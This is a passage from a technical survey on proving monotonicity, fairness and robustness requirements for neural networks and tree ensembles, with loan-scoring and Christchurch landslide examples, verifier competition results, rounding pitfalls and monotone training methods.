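Anagha Athavale and colleagues applied self-composition to robustness and fairness in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*. Robustness over all inputs has an awkward feature. Wherever a classifier switches from one class to another, there are two almost identical inputs on either side of the boundary, so only a network that gives everyone the same label can satisfy the requirement. Athavale and colleagues therefore exempt decisions in which the network has little confidence:

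for all x and x′: if x and x′ are related and conf(f(x)) > κ, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

Two inputs are "related" for robustness if they are close together, and for fairness if they differ in a protected attribute but are otherwise close. The confidence, conf, is the highest class probability given by the network's softmax function.

Softmax contains exponentials, which the verifier Marabou cannot handle. Athavale and colleagues replaced them with a function made of 35 straight segments and proved how large the resulting error can be. To establish the property for confidences above κ, the verifier has to prove it for the approximate network above κ − b, where

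b = (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2 · 0.005

for n classes. With two classes b is only 0.01, so a yes-or-no loan decision loses almost nothing. With five classes it is about 0.34, and a guarantee for confidences above 0.9 requires a proof for everything above 0.56.

The experiments used four networks with up to 50 units each. These are the fairness results:

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Confidence threshold | Result | Time |
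|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | sex | 0.5 | proved | 10 seconds |
| German credit | age | 0.5 | proved | 11 seconds |
| COMPAS | sex | 0.5 | counterexample | 7 seconds |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.5 | counterexample | 18 seconds |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.99 | counterexample | 26 seconds |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.999 | proved | 171 minutes |

The COMPAS network sometimes makes different predictions for people who differ in ethnicity, even when it is more than 99 percent confident about one of them. The check in the last row took about 400 times as long as the one above it because a verifier can stop at the first counterexample but must cover every case to prove that a requirement holds.

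The proofs for the credit network look strong, because with two classes the confidence is never below 0.5 and the threshold exempts almost nobody. But 70 percent of the applicants in the dataset are good risks, and the network's accuracy is 71 percent. A network that approved everyone would be about as accurate and perfectly fair. The credit network does not make the same decision for everyone, since the robustness queries found nearby applicants with different decisions at thresholds below 0.7, but it may refuse so few people that the fairness requirement is easy to meet.

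The construction does not depend on fairness, so checking the income rule would only require changing the conditions on the two copies' inputs and outputs. The confidence threshold is then unnecessary, because the income rule allows a boundary between refusal and approval as long as the approvals are on the higher-income side.

### Splitting on differences

Tracking differences through a deep network is harder than in the examples above, because in later layers a unit's input may have risen or fallen. In either case, the output changes in the same direction by at most as much. A method called RaVeN covers both cases with a single pair of lines, which loosens the bounds. For example, when the input may change by anything from −1 to 1, these lines allow the output to change by up to 0.5 even if the input did not change.

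*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes this slack by splitting on the sign of the difference, so that one part of the problem assumes the unit's input is higher in the first copy and the other assumes it is higher in the second. Ordinary branch and bound would split on whether the unit is on or off in one of the copies. The paper's tool, SABRE, chooses the unit by using a related optimisation problem to estimate how much each possible split would tighten the final bound.

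In tests on 817 problems with networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs, SABRE solved more than branch and bound on individual units, and did so faster. Choosing units by the estimate also worked better than choosing them at random. SABRE is still incomplete. Knowing the sign of a difference doesn't determine whether a unit is on or off, so SABRE can't prove some true requirements however often it splits.

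All 817 problems concerned robustness, meaning that if two inputs differ by at most ε, the outputs may differ by at most δ. Athavale and colleagues measured only robustness and fairness, so neither experiment tested how well these methods prove a rule like monotonicity. SABRE's way of calculating differences should also work for the income rule, and the first layer is easier to handle than in a robustness problem, where every input can differ in either direction. Only income differs between the two applicants, and the direction is known, so the input of each unit in the first layer changes in a direction given by the sign of its weight for income. Splitting on differences is therefore needed only from the second layer on.

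### How hard the worst case is

Better algorithms can reduce the number of cases, but probably not for every network. Checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Adrian Wurm proves this in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, starting from the problem of deciding whether some choice of values for a set of yes-or-no variables makes every clause in a list true, where a clause is a condition such as "a or not b or c". No known method is fast on every such list.

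From any list of clauses, Wurm builds a small ReLU network q(z) with values between 0 and 1. If no choice of values satisfies all the clauses, q is 0 everywhere. If some choice does, q reaches 1 there. Wurm then adds one more input t, between 0 and 1, and one more unit:

M(z, t) = ReLU(q(z) − t).

If q is 0 everywhere, M is also 0 everywhere and therefore monotone. If q(z) = c > 0 for some z, then M falls from c to 0 as t rises from 0 to c. So M never decreases in t exactly when the clauses cannot all be true, and a monotonicity checker that was fast on every network would also solve the clause problem quickly. An earlier study of rules extracted from neural networks had already established this result for a more general kind of monotonicity, in which a matrix defines which of two inputs counts as higher.

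Wurm proves the same complexity for deciding whether two ReLU networks compute the same function and for verifying a form of fairness. Checking monotonicity is thus no harder in the worst case than the problems verifiers were built to solve, and the same solvers apply. For networks with smooth units such as sigmoids, the problem is at least as hard as a class of questions about polynomials over the real numbers.

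A bank should expect some queries to time out, but a timeout is not evidence that the rule holds or that it fails. The result concerns arbitrary networks, so some kinds can still be easy to check, such as networks that are monotone by design.

### What verifiers manage in competition

The yearly competition is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists 25 benchmarks and seven ranked tools, and the 2026 competition had 30 and 13. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the 2026 regular track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

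The largest network had 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances. Each instance changes the pixels of one given photograph, in some cases a single pixel, and such small changes leave most units in the same state. A loan model is more like the ACAS Xu networks, which have only about 13,000 parameters but whose few inputs vary over wide ranges. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of about two minutes each.

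Judging by their descriptions and names, ten of the 30 benchmarks include application requirements other than robustness. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on these ten. Of the other 20, twelve concern only robustness, four are artificial or modified problems for testing the verifiers, and four have no description.

| Benchmark | What the network must do | Proved | Counterexample | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
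| ACAS Xu | follow rules for collision avoidance | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| NN4Sys | keep errors small and be monotone, in database and video software | 194 | 0 | 194 |
| Collins RUL | predict the remaining life of aircraft parts plausibly | 45 | 17 | 62 |
| LinearizeNN | stay close to a simpler model of an aircraft controller | 59 | 1 | 60 |
| ml4acopf | respect the limits of a power grid | 62 | 6 | 69 |
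| LSNC | keep a drone stable | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| cersyve | certify that a controlled system stays safe | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Nonlinear cruise control | meet nonlinear conditions for a car | 34 | 16 | 50 |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | agree with another network of the same structure | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | be monotone | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The last row is weak evidence about proving monotonicity, because none of the 50 requirements held. Four tools found all 50 counterexamples and a fifth found 47. NN4Sys is better evidence. It includes networks that estimate how many records a database query will return, whose output must increase with the input, and α,β-CROWN proved every instance. The Collins benchmark includes monotonicity only near chosen inputs, for shifts of 5 to 20 percent. Every verifier in the CAISAR experiments ran out of time on two-network comparisons, but these also look feasible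 now, at least for small networks of the same structure.

Eight of the 13 verifiers lost points for at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample, with 58 such cases for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Anybody can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but users have to trust a "proved" result that comes without a proof. The organisers want verifiers to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check.

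### Real numbers and the numbers a computer uses

A proof about g treats x as a real number. The bank's computer typically stores it with 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits, and rounds after each operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show that this can destroy monotonicity. Their example is SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

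SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1).

Over the real numbers, SoftSign always increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, while an input of about 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. The decrease comes from rounding when 1 is added in the denominator. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2⁻²⁰ apart, and the second input is three of these steps above 15. Adding 1 gives a number three steps above 16, where the spacing is twice as wide, so the computer rounds the sum up to four steps above 16. The denominator therefore grows by four steps while the numerator grows by only three, and the quotient falls.

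The dip is about 0.00000006, and it changes a decision only if the cut-off lies inside it. Larger networks add up many such errors, and the total depends on the order of the operations, which can differ between machines. Manino and colleagues cite research showing that these discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many proofs by neural network verifiers.

The 2026 competition probably contains an example. On the cruise-control benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of 50 instances while two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one instance received both a proof and a counterexample. The organisers penalised none of the tools. Under their rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy the precondition exactly, and a standard program then runs the network on that input. If the output breaks the requirement only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the counterexample earns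 full points but does not refute another tool's proof.

One response is to verify the program that actually runs. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 verification problems in C, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and gave them to eight tools made for checking ordinary software. On average, the tools answered 11 percent correctly and 3 percent incorrectly, and left the rest undecided. PyRAT, a verifier made for neural networks, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

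A bank can also allow for rounding error by proving a slightly stronger requirement than it needs. Suppose incomes are whole dollars and a verifier proves, over the real numbers, that each extra dollar raises the score by at least m. If rounding changes each score by less than m/2, a higher income still gets a higher score on the bank's computer. This doesn't work where the score is flat, because there is no margin for error. The bank can then prove only that a higher income never lowers the score by more than the combined rounding error in the two scores.

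## Proving requirements for tree ensembles

Loan records are tabular data, with one row per applicant and one column for each fact, such as income or debt. Practitioners tend to prefer tree ensembles for such data. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) cites studies in which these models predict better than neural networks. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Gradient boosting, the method used by XGBoost and LightGBM, trains the trees one after another, each to correct the errors left by the earlier ones.

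Each tree divides the possible inputs into boxes, such as "income under 12,000 and debt under 500", and gives every applicant in a box the same number. Any overlap between boxes from different trees is also a box. Zhao and colleagues state as a lemma that an ensemble therefore splits the whole input space into separate boxes and has a constant output on each. An ensemble is simpler in this respect than a ReLU network, which is linear on each of its pieces.

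### A two-tree loan model

Suppose a bank's model consists of two trees and grants a loan when the score is above 0:

```
T1 = if income < 12000
       then (if debt < 500 then 0.3 else -0.6)
       else (if income < 30000 then -0.2 else 0.5)
T2 = if late_payments < 1 then 0.1 else -0.4
score = T1 + T2
```

An SMT solver accepts these nested if-then-else terms directly. To check "no income, no loan", the bank adds the negated rule, income = 0 and score > 0, and asks the solver for values of debt and late payments that make the whole formula true. With an income of 0, T1 can only be 0.3 or −0.6. If T1 is 0.3 and T2 is 0.1, the score is 0.4, so the solver returns a counterexample such as an applicant with no income, no debt and no late payments.

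If the bank changes the leaf value 0.3 to −0.3, the four possible sums are −0.2, −0.7, −0.5 and −1.0. None is above 0, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves the rule for every debt and every number of late payments.

The solver can always decide such a query, given enough time, because every condition compares an input with a constant and every output is a sum of constants. Boosted classifiers usually turn the score into a probability with the sigmoid function, which solvers handle badly. The query can leave the sigmoid out because the probability exceeds 50 percent exactly when the score exceeds 0.

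### Four rules for the ground at Christchurch

Kumar used this encoding to check models of sideways ground movement in the Christchurch earthquake. The largest part of the work concerns an XGBoost model with 100 trees and 2,380 leaves. It has four inputs: the depth g of the groundwater in metres, the distance ℓ to the nearest riverbank or other open edge in kilometres, the slope s in percent, and the peak ground acceleration p as a multiple of gravity. The model predicts a slide when its score f is above 0. The specifications are:

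- A: if g > 5, then f(g, ℓ, s, p) ≤ 0.
- B: if p₁ ≤ p₂, then f(g, ℓ, s, p₁) ≤ f(g, ℓ, s, p₂).
- C: if ℓ > 2.5 and p < 0.35, then f(g, ℓ, s, p) ≤ 0.
- D: if s < 0.1, ℓ > 2.5 and p < 0.35, then f(g, ℓ, s, p) ≤ 0.

Only B compares two runs. D is C restricted to flat ground, so any model that satisfies C also satisfies D.

Kumar also checked explainable boosting machines, which sum one curve for each input and one surface for each of several pairs of inputs. These models translate into if-then-else terms in the same way.

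| Model | A | B | C | D | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | violated | violated | violated | violated | 82.5% |
| XGBoost, monotone in g, ℓ and p | violated | proved | violated | violated | 69.3% |
| Additive, unconstrained | violated | violated | violated | violated | 80.1% |
| Additive, monotone in p | violated | proved | violated | violated | 70.5% |
| Additive, monotone in all four inputs | violated | proved | proved | proved | 67.2% |

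The solver took less than a second to find each violation in the unconstrained XGBoost model. In one violation, raising the acceleration from 0.42 to 0.52 lowered a site's score by 0.15. The violation of C would have been hard to find by testing. A grid with 200 values per input, or 1.6 billion sites, took 184 seconds to evaluate and contained no violation, while the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The model violated C only on nearly flat ground between 2.500 and 2.505 kilometres from an open edge, a strip narrower than one step of the grid.

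An engineer could reasonably dismiss a strip five metres wide, since a rule that started at 2.51 kilometres would not cover it. The violation of A is more serious, because the model broke the rule at every groundwater threshold Kumar tried, from 3 to 6 metres in half-metre steps.

### Verify, fix, verify again

Kumar recommends a loop in which an engineer trains a model for accuracy, checks every specification, uses the counterexamples to choose a fix, then retrains and checks again. The fix for B was monotone constraints, a training option that limits the direction in which an input can move the prediction. In the second check, the new XGBoost model satisfied B but still violated the other three rules.

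Monotone constraints cannot guarantee A because they control the direction of an effect but not its size. Deeper groundwater now never raises the predicted risk, but the other inputs can still outweigh its effect. In the new counterexample, the model predicts a slide at a site 11 metres from an open edge, although the groundwater is 5.014 metres deep and the shaking is the weakest in the permitted range.

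The additive model with constraints on all four inputs comes closest. Kumar describes its violation of A as thin, because the counterexample has a predicted probability of 50.3 percent. But a solver can return any counterexample, and the worst one may be much worse. For the unconstrained XGBoost model, one counterexample to A has a probability of 52 percent and another has 91 percent. When a model is monotone in every input, the worst case is a site with groundwater just over 5 metres deep, zero distance to the edge, the steepest slope and the strongest shaking. Running the model once on that site would show how badly it can violate A.

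The constraints lowered the monotone XGBoost model's accuracy by 13.2 percentage points, and constraining the acceleration alone lowered the additive model's by 9.6. Since 58 percent of the sites did not slide, a model that never predicted a slide would satisfy all four rules with about 58 percent accuracy, only nine points below the most compliant model.

None of the 33 variants combined full compliance with more than 80 percent accuracy, but Kumar checked them less thoroughly than the results in the table. Kumar measured only B across all the variants, by varying the acceleration at 120 sampled sites. Every variant above 80 percent accuracy broke B in these samples, so none of them complied fully. The comparison doesn't show how many of the less accurate variants satisfy A, C and D.

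### What feature attributions miss

Engineers often inspect a model with SHAP, a method that divides a single prediction into contributions from the inputs. Kumar applied it to the counterexample with a probability of 91 percent, a site whose groundwater is 5.65 metres deep:

| Input | Value | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to an open edge | 1.21 km | +1.67 |
| Peak ground acceleration | 0.51 | +0.61 |
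| Slope | 4.86% | +0.52 |
| Groundwater depth | 5.65 m | −0.12 |

An engineer who read this attribution would see a fairly close riverbank, strong shaking and a steep slope, and would probably accept the prediction. Groundwater comes last, although it is the reason the prediction breaks the rule. The attribution correctly shows that groundwater had almost no influence, but it can't show that groundwater should have been decisive, because it contains no information about how the model should behave.

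Attributions can still help find faults. A SHAP plot of all the test sites shows the effect of acceleration dropping between 0.42 and 0.52, and an earlier study noticed the fault in B this way. But like testing, such a plot cannot rule out violations at other sites.

### Checking each tree separately

It took 480 seconds to prove B for the monotone XGBoost model using two copies of the whole ensemble. Kumar also proved it in 0.6 seconds by checking each of the 100 trees separately. This is enough because if no tree's output falls when p rises, the sum can't fall either.

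The shortcut avoids the rounding problem that affects networks. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so a sum of monotone trees stays monotone in 32-bit arithmetic if the computer always adds the trees' outputs in the same order.

An ensemble can satisfy the rule even if some of its trees break it. Suppose that when income rises, one tree's output falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and another's rises from 0 to 0.4. The first tree breaks the rule, but the sum rises from 0.3 to 0.6. A failed check on one tree is therefore not a counterexample for the ensemble, and the bank has to return to the query with two copies. The shortcut suits ensembles trained with monotone constraints, which apply to every tree. In an unconstrained ensemble, later trees correct earlier ones, so some of them will usually break the rule.

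Checking each tree separately is also nearly useless for proving pairwise monotonicity. For example, a rule might require another payment 90 days late to raise the predicted risk at least as much as another payment 30 days late. A tree that tests only the number of 30-day delays can raise the risk for the shorter delay but not for the longer one, so it fails the check even if the other trees make the whole ensemble satisfy the rule.

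### Sensitivity to chosen inputs

Several groups have worked on a more general question about pairs of inputs. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, call an ensemble sensitive to a set F of inputs if two applicants who differ only in F get different decisions. A stricter version ignores changes between two uncertain predictions. For a margin p, it requires a pair x and x′ with

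probability(x) ≥ 0.5 + p and probability(x′) ≤ 0.5 − p.

When F contains only sex, proving that the ensemble is not sensitive proves fairness in the sense used earlier. A loan model should be sensitive to income, so for income the bank would add the condition that the applicant who gets the loan has the lower income. The query then searches for violations of the income rule. The plain sensitivity query is also useful because it can reveal that a model satisfies such a rule only trivially.

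Finding such a pair is NP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as finding a monotonicity violation in a ReLU network. Ahmad and colleagues proved NP-completeness for a single input and trees of depth 3, which have at most three splits on any path. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proved it for trees of depth 1.

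The proof starts from the problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 9 and the target is 14. Three trees each test a different yes-or-no input and add 3, 5 and 9 respectively to the score if the answer is yes. A fourth tree tests one more input and adds −14.5 for no or −13.5 for yes. If the chosen numbers add up to 14, as 5 and 9 do, changing the fourth input from no to yes raises the score from −0.5 to 0.5 and flips the decision. If they add up to 13 or less, the score stays negative, and if they add up to 15 or more, it stays positive. The decision is therefore sensitive to the fourth input exactly when some choice of numbers adds up to the target.

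When every tree tests only one input, the bank can easily check whether the score is monotone in income by adding up the trees that test income and seeing whether the total ever falls. Checking whether the decisions are monotone at one particular cut-off is hard, because swapping the two values of the fourth tree in the construction turns the number problem into that question. A bank may therefore find it easier to prove the stricter requirement, that the score is monotone.

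These results concern arbitrary ensembles. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues study a restricted class called large-spread ensembles, whose robustness can be verified in polynomial time. This result doesn't carry over directly to the income rule, because robustness compares inputs that are close together, whereas two incomes may be far apart.

### How large an ensemble the solvers can handle

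Solvers can handle many realistic ensembles when the encoding suits the problem. Ahmad and colleagues replaced each number with yes-or-no variables such as "income is below 12,000", since the trees use no other information about income. They rounded the leaf values in a direction that keeps every proof valid, although counterexamples may fall slightly short of the margin p. A plain SMT encoding exceeded the one-hour limit on 8 of their 13 ensembles. Their tool averaged 16 seconds per input on an ensemble of 200 trees of depth 6, but about 20 minutes per input on 100 trees of depth 8, where some inputs timed out.

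Varshney and colleagues used mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a linear formula in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their main improvement is similar to tracking the difference between two copies of a neural network. If the path to a leaf never tests the input on which the two applicants differ, either both applicants reach that leaf or neither does. Its value then cancels out of the difference between their scores, so the solver can ignore it. In 1,290 queries, the new tool was about five times faster on average than Ahmad and colleagues' tool. It finished every query within an hour, while the older tool timed out on 205. The largest models had 800 trees with a maximum depth of 5 or 6 and were trained on German credit data. The tool can also look for counterexamples that resemble real records.

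### How much of the input space is affected

A bank cannot tell from one counterexample whether a fault affects a single odd combination of inputs or a large part of the population. Zhao and colleagues built BoxQTE, which examines pairs of boxes and calculates upper and lower bounds on the share of inputs for which a fairness or robustness requirement holds. A user can stop it at any time and still have valid bounds.

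*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts sensitive regions instead. The thresholds in all the trees divide the input space into a grid of cells. A cell is sensitive if changing the chosen inputs, while crossing no more than a set number of thresholds, can lead to another cell whose score differs by more than a set gap. In one example with two trees, 2 of 9 cells are sensitive. Counting the sensitive cells exactly takes too long for large ensembles, so the paper's tool, XCount, estimates the number. In the experiments, each estimate had at least a 90 percent chance of being within 10 percent of the true count.

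Counting is much harder than finding one pair. With half an hour and 4 gigabytes of memory per query, XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 queries on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees, compared with 721 for the next best method. It solved fewer than half of the queries on ensembles with more than 400 different thresholds.

Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1 percent of the input space. Such a limit depends heavily on what is counted. In the original two-tree loan model, the thresholds create 3 · 2 · 2 = 12 cells:

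| Debt | Late payments | Income under 12,000 | 12,000 to 29,999 | 30,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 500 | none | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| under 500 | one or more | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| 500 or more | none | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 500 or more | one or more | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0.1 |

The decisions break the income rule only in the first row, where the bank grants loans to applicants with incomes below 12,000 and refuses those with incomes just above. These two cells are 17 percent of the 12 cells. If incomes go up to 200,000, debts up to 100,000 and late payments up to 20, they contain only about 0.004 percent of all possible applicants. Yet people with modest incomes, little debt and no late payments may be a large share of the bank's customers. To find that share, the bank has to count its own records in the two cells.

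### Glitches

The first row of the table also shows a pattern that needs no prior opinion about the direction of an effect. As income rises, the model grants a loan, then refuses one, then grants one again. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, call such a reversal a glitch. It consists of three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ in only one feature, in increasing order, where the output at x is either lower than both others or higher than both. Its magnitude is

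min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / |x⁺ − x⁻|,

so a large swing over a short distance counts most. Showing a glitch takes three runs, because any two outputs are compatible with a function that only rises or only falls.

A monotone model has no glitches, but a model without glitches can still break a monotonicity rule, for example if its score falls steadily with income when it should rise. The concept of a glitch is most useful where an effect may legitimately change direction. For example, a lender might expect risk to fall with age and later rise again. That broad bend is a glitch of small magnitude, and a threshold on magnitude separates it from a narrow spike.

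Chandra and colleagues found a spike in a model that predicts from cell images whether a breast lump is malignant. One input measures how dented the cells' outlines are, and more dents usually indicate a higher risk. With all other inputs fixed, raising this measurement from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then to 0.0539 changed the predicted probability of cancer from 80 percent to 29 percent and then to 71 percent. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

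Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. The search needs three copies of the ensemble, one for each input in the triple. Chandra and colleagues tried it on 15 models with 4 to 1,000 trees, limiting each query to about 83 minutes. The SMT solver Z3 finished none of the queries about individual features for ten of the models, while mixed-integer programming answered most of them, including those for the two models with 1,000 trees. Searching for the largest glitch in a model was harder and ran out of time on five of the 15. In those cases the optimiser still returned the largest glitch it had found, which is a real fault even if a larger one exists.

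## Making a model meet its requirements

After finding a counterexample, the bank still needs a model that satisfies the requirement. It can choose a kind of model that cannot violate the requirement, penalise violations during training, change the parameters of a trained model, or correct the outputs while the model is in use.

### Trees with monotone constraints

XGBoost and LightGBM can enforce monotonicity in chosen inputs while they grow each tree. For a score that must not fall as income rises, the procedure is:

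1. For each possible split on income, calculate the values of the two new leaves. Reject the split if the lower-income leaf would have the higher value.
2. After accepting a split on income, take the midpoint of the two values. Every leaf that later grows on the lower-income side must stay at or below the midpoint, and every leaf on the other side at or above it.
3. Pass these limits down through all later splits, including splits on other inputs, and move any leaf value that crosses a limit back to it.

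Rejecting splits is not enough by itself. Suppose a split at an income of 12,000 assigns −0.3 to people below it and 0.1 to people above it, so the midpoint is −0.1. The algorithm then splits the lower side on debt, which has no constraint, and the best fit for low earners with little debt is 0.3. Without limits, these people would score higher than equally indebted people who earn more. Step 3 lowers their value to the midpoint, −0.1.

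Two applicants who differ only in income follow the same path through such a tree until a split on income separates them. After that split, the poorer applicant can reach only leaves with values at or below the midpoint, and the richer one only leaves with values at or above it. Each tree is therefore monotone, and so is the sum of the trees.

The midpoint is often stricter than necessary. If every leaf on the higher-income side ends up at 0.05 or more, the low earners could safely have had 0.05 instead of −0.1. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (2020) proposes two alternatives to LightGBM's original method. Both consistently gave better results, and the faster one took hardly any extra time. The paper also adds a penalty for splitting on constrained inputs, which varies with the split's depth in the tree.

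The guarantee depends on a correct implementation. Sharma and Wehrheim found violations even in LightGBM models trained with this option, so it makes sense to check the finished trees one by one, as Kumar did.

These constraints can also enforce strong pairwise monotonicity between long and short payment delays. The bank only has to record the total number of delays and the number of long ones, and constrain the predicted risk to increase with both.

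### Monotone networks

A neural network is monotone if all its weights are non-negative and its units apply an increasing function, such as ReLU. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) calls this the oldest and simplest way to make a network monotone, and traces it to a 1993 paper by Archer and Wang.

To prove it, take a layer h(x) = σ(Wx + b) and two inputs with x ≤ x′ in every component. Each component of W(x′ − x) is a sum of products of non-negative numbers, so Wx + b ≤ Wx′ + b. Since σ is increasing, h(x) ≤ h(x′). The next layer therefore receives ordered inputs, and the argument repeats up to the output. If the score should fall as debt rises, the bank feeds in the negative of the debt. Inputs without a required direction can have first-layer weights of either sign, because their values are the same for both applicants.

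With ReLU units, this design rules out many useful functions. ReLU is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases, and sums with non-negative weights and further ReLU units preserve convexity. The network therefore cannot represent a score that rises quickly at low incomes and slowly at high ones, such as g(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(x − 1). The two-copy proof showed that g is monotone even though it has a negative weight.

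Bounded functions such as the sigmoid remove this restriction, but they make training harder and cannot follow a trend that continues beyond the data. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, use ReLU together with its mirror image, ReLU′(z) = −ReLU(−z), which equals min(z, 0). For x from 0 to 2, the example becomes

g(x) = 0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU′(x − 1) + 0.5,

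with no negative weights. Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers that alternate between the two kinds of unit can fit any monotone function at any finite set of points.

They also remove the need to restrict the weights during training. Their layer splits the weight matrix W into its positive part W⁺ and its negative part W⁻ and calculates

W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b.

The first term increases with x because W⁺ is non-negative. The second term also increases, because σ(−x) decreases with x and W⁻ is non-positive. The layer is therefore monotone for any values of W, so standard training software can adjust them freely.

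Lattice networks instead use lattices, which are look-up tables that store output values at the corners of a grid and interpolate between them. A lattice is monotone in income if its stored values never fall from one corner to the next as income rises. The training program can enforce this with simple inequalities. A finer grid lets an input's effect level off or accelerate. However, even the coarsest grid has 2ⁿ corners for n inputs, or about a million for 20, so deep lattice networks combine many small lattices.

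*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) presents another design, which runs several branches in parallel and outputs the smallest result. Each branch takes the largest of several weighted sums with non-negative weights and passes it through a small monotone network. Every step preserves order, and the design can still approximate any monotone function.

On a loan-default dataset with 28 inputs, five of them monotone, the network by Sartor and colleagues reached 65.4% accuracy. A network with non-negative weights and sigmoid units reached 65.2%, deep lattices 65.1% and monotone XGBoost 63.7%. The differences were larger for predicting heart disease, where the new network reached 94%, the sigmoid network 89% and deep lattices 86%. All these models are monotone, so the comparison does not measure how much requiring monotonicity reduces accuracy.

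### The cost of monotonicity in credit models

*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) measured how monotonicity constraints affect predictive performance on five public credit datasets, using the boosting libraries XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. CatBoost enforces these constraints partly by shrinking leaf values in every boosting round.

The main measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Koklev reports the relative loss,

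(AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints,

so a loss of 2% would reduce an AUC of 0.80 to 0.784.

For each dataset and library, the constrained and unconstrained models used the same training records, test records and inputs, and were tuned over the same grid of 256 or 625 training settings. Koklev then resampled the test records 1,000 times and evaluated both models on each sample to see how much the loss varied. Koklev constrained an input only if economic reasoning, earlier research and the training data all supported the constraint's direction.

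In a separate test using only XGBoost, Koklev reversed every constraint, so that a higher income, for example, could only raise the predicted risk. The last column of the table gives the loss from this test.

| Dataset | Training records | Inputs constrained | XGBoost | LightGBM | CatBoost | Constraints reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 1.1% | 0.2% | −0.5% | 2.5% |
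| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.3% | 2.9% | 2.0% | about 3.7% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 9.7% |

The loss from correct constraints was at most 2.9%, and no more than about 0.2% on the two largest datasets. It was statistically distinguishable from zero in 10 of the 15 comparisons, but in none of those on the German dataset, because that dataset has only 300 test records.

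The reversed constraints worsened performance by 8.6% on average, compared with 0.9% for the correct ones in XGBoost. This rules out the possibility that the correct constraints did little harm only because they hardly affected the models. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, constraining the same six inputs worsened performance by 0.2% in one direction and 21.2% in the other.

The Polish data are the exception. Reversed constraints reduced performance there only 1.6 times as much as the correct ones did, so the data are only weak evidence for the chosen directions. Koklev attributes the large loss to the high number of constraints relative to the number of records. Another possible reason is that the inputs are financial ratios calculated partly from the same figures, so raising one while the other 63 stay fixed may not describe any real company.

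The AUC also understates the damage here, because it depends only on how the model ranks companies. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, also depends on the probabilities, and it worsened by about 13% on the Polish data with all three libraries. A bank that sets interest rates by predicted risk would notice this more than the change in ranking.

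### Why the Christchurch models lost more

Monotone constraints reduced the accuracy of Kumar's XGBoost model by 13.2 percentage points. This drop can't be compared directly with a loss in AUC, because accuracy depends on a single cut-off. If the constraints move many sites' scores slightly across that cut-off, accuracy can drop a lot while the ranking, and so the AUC, changes little.

The Christchurch data also resemble the Polish data in size and in the large share of constrained inputs. But that share can't be the whole explanation, because Give Me Some Credit had constraints on six of ten inputs and lost almost nothing.

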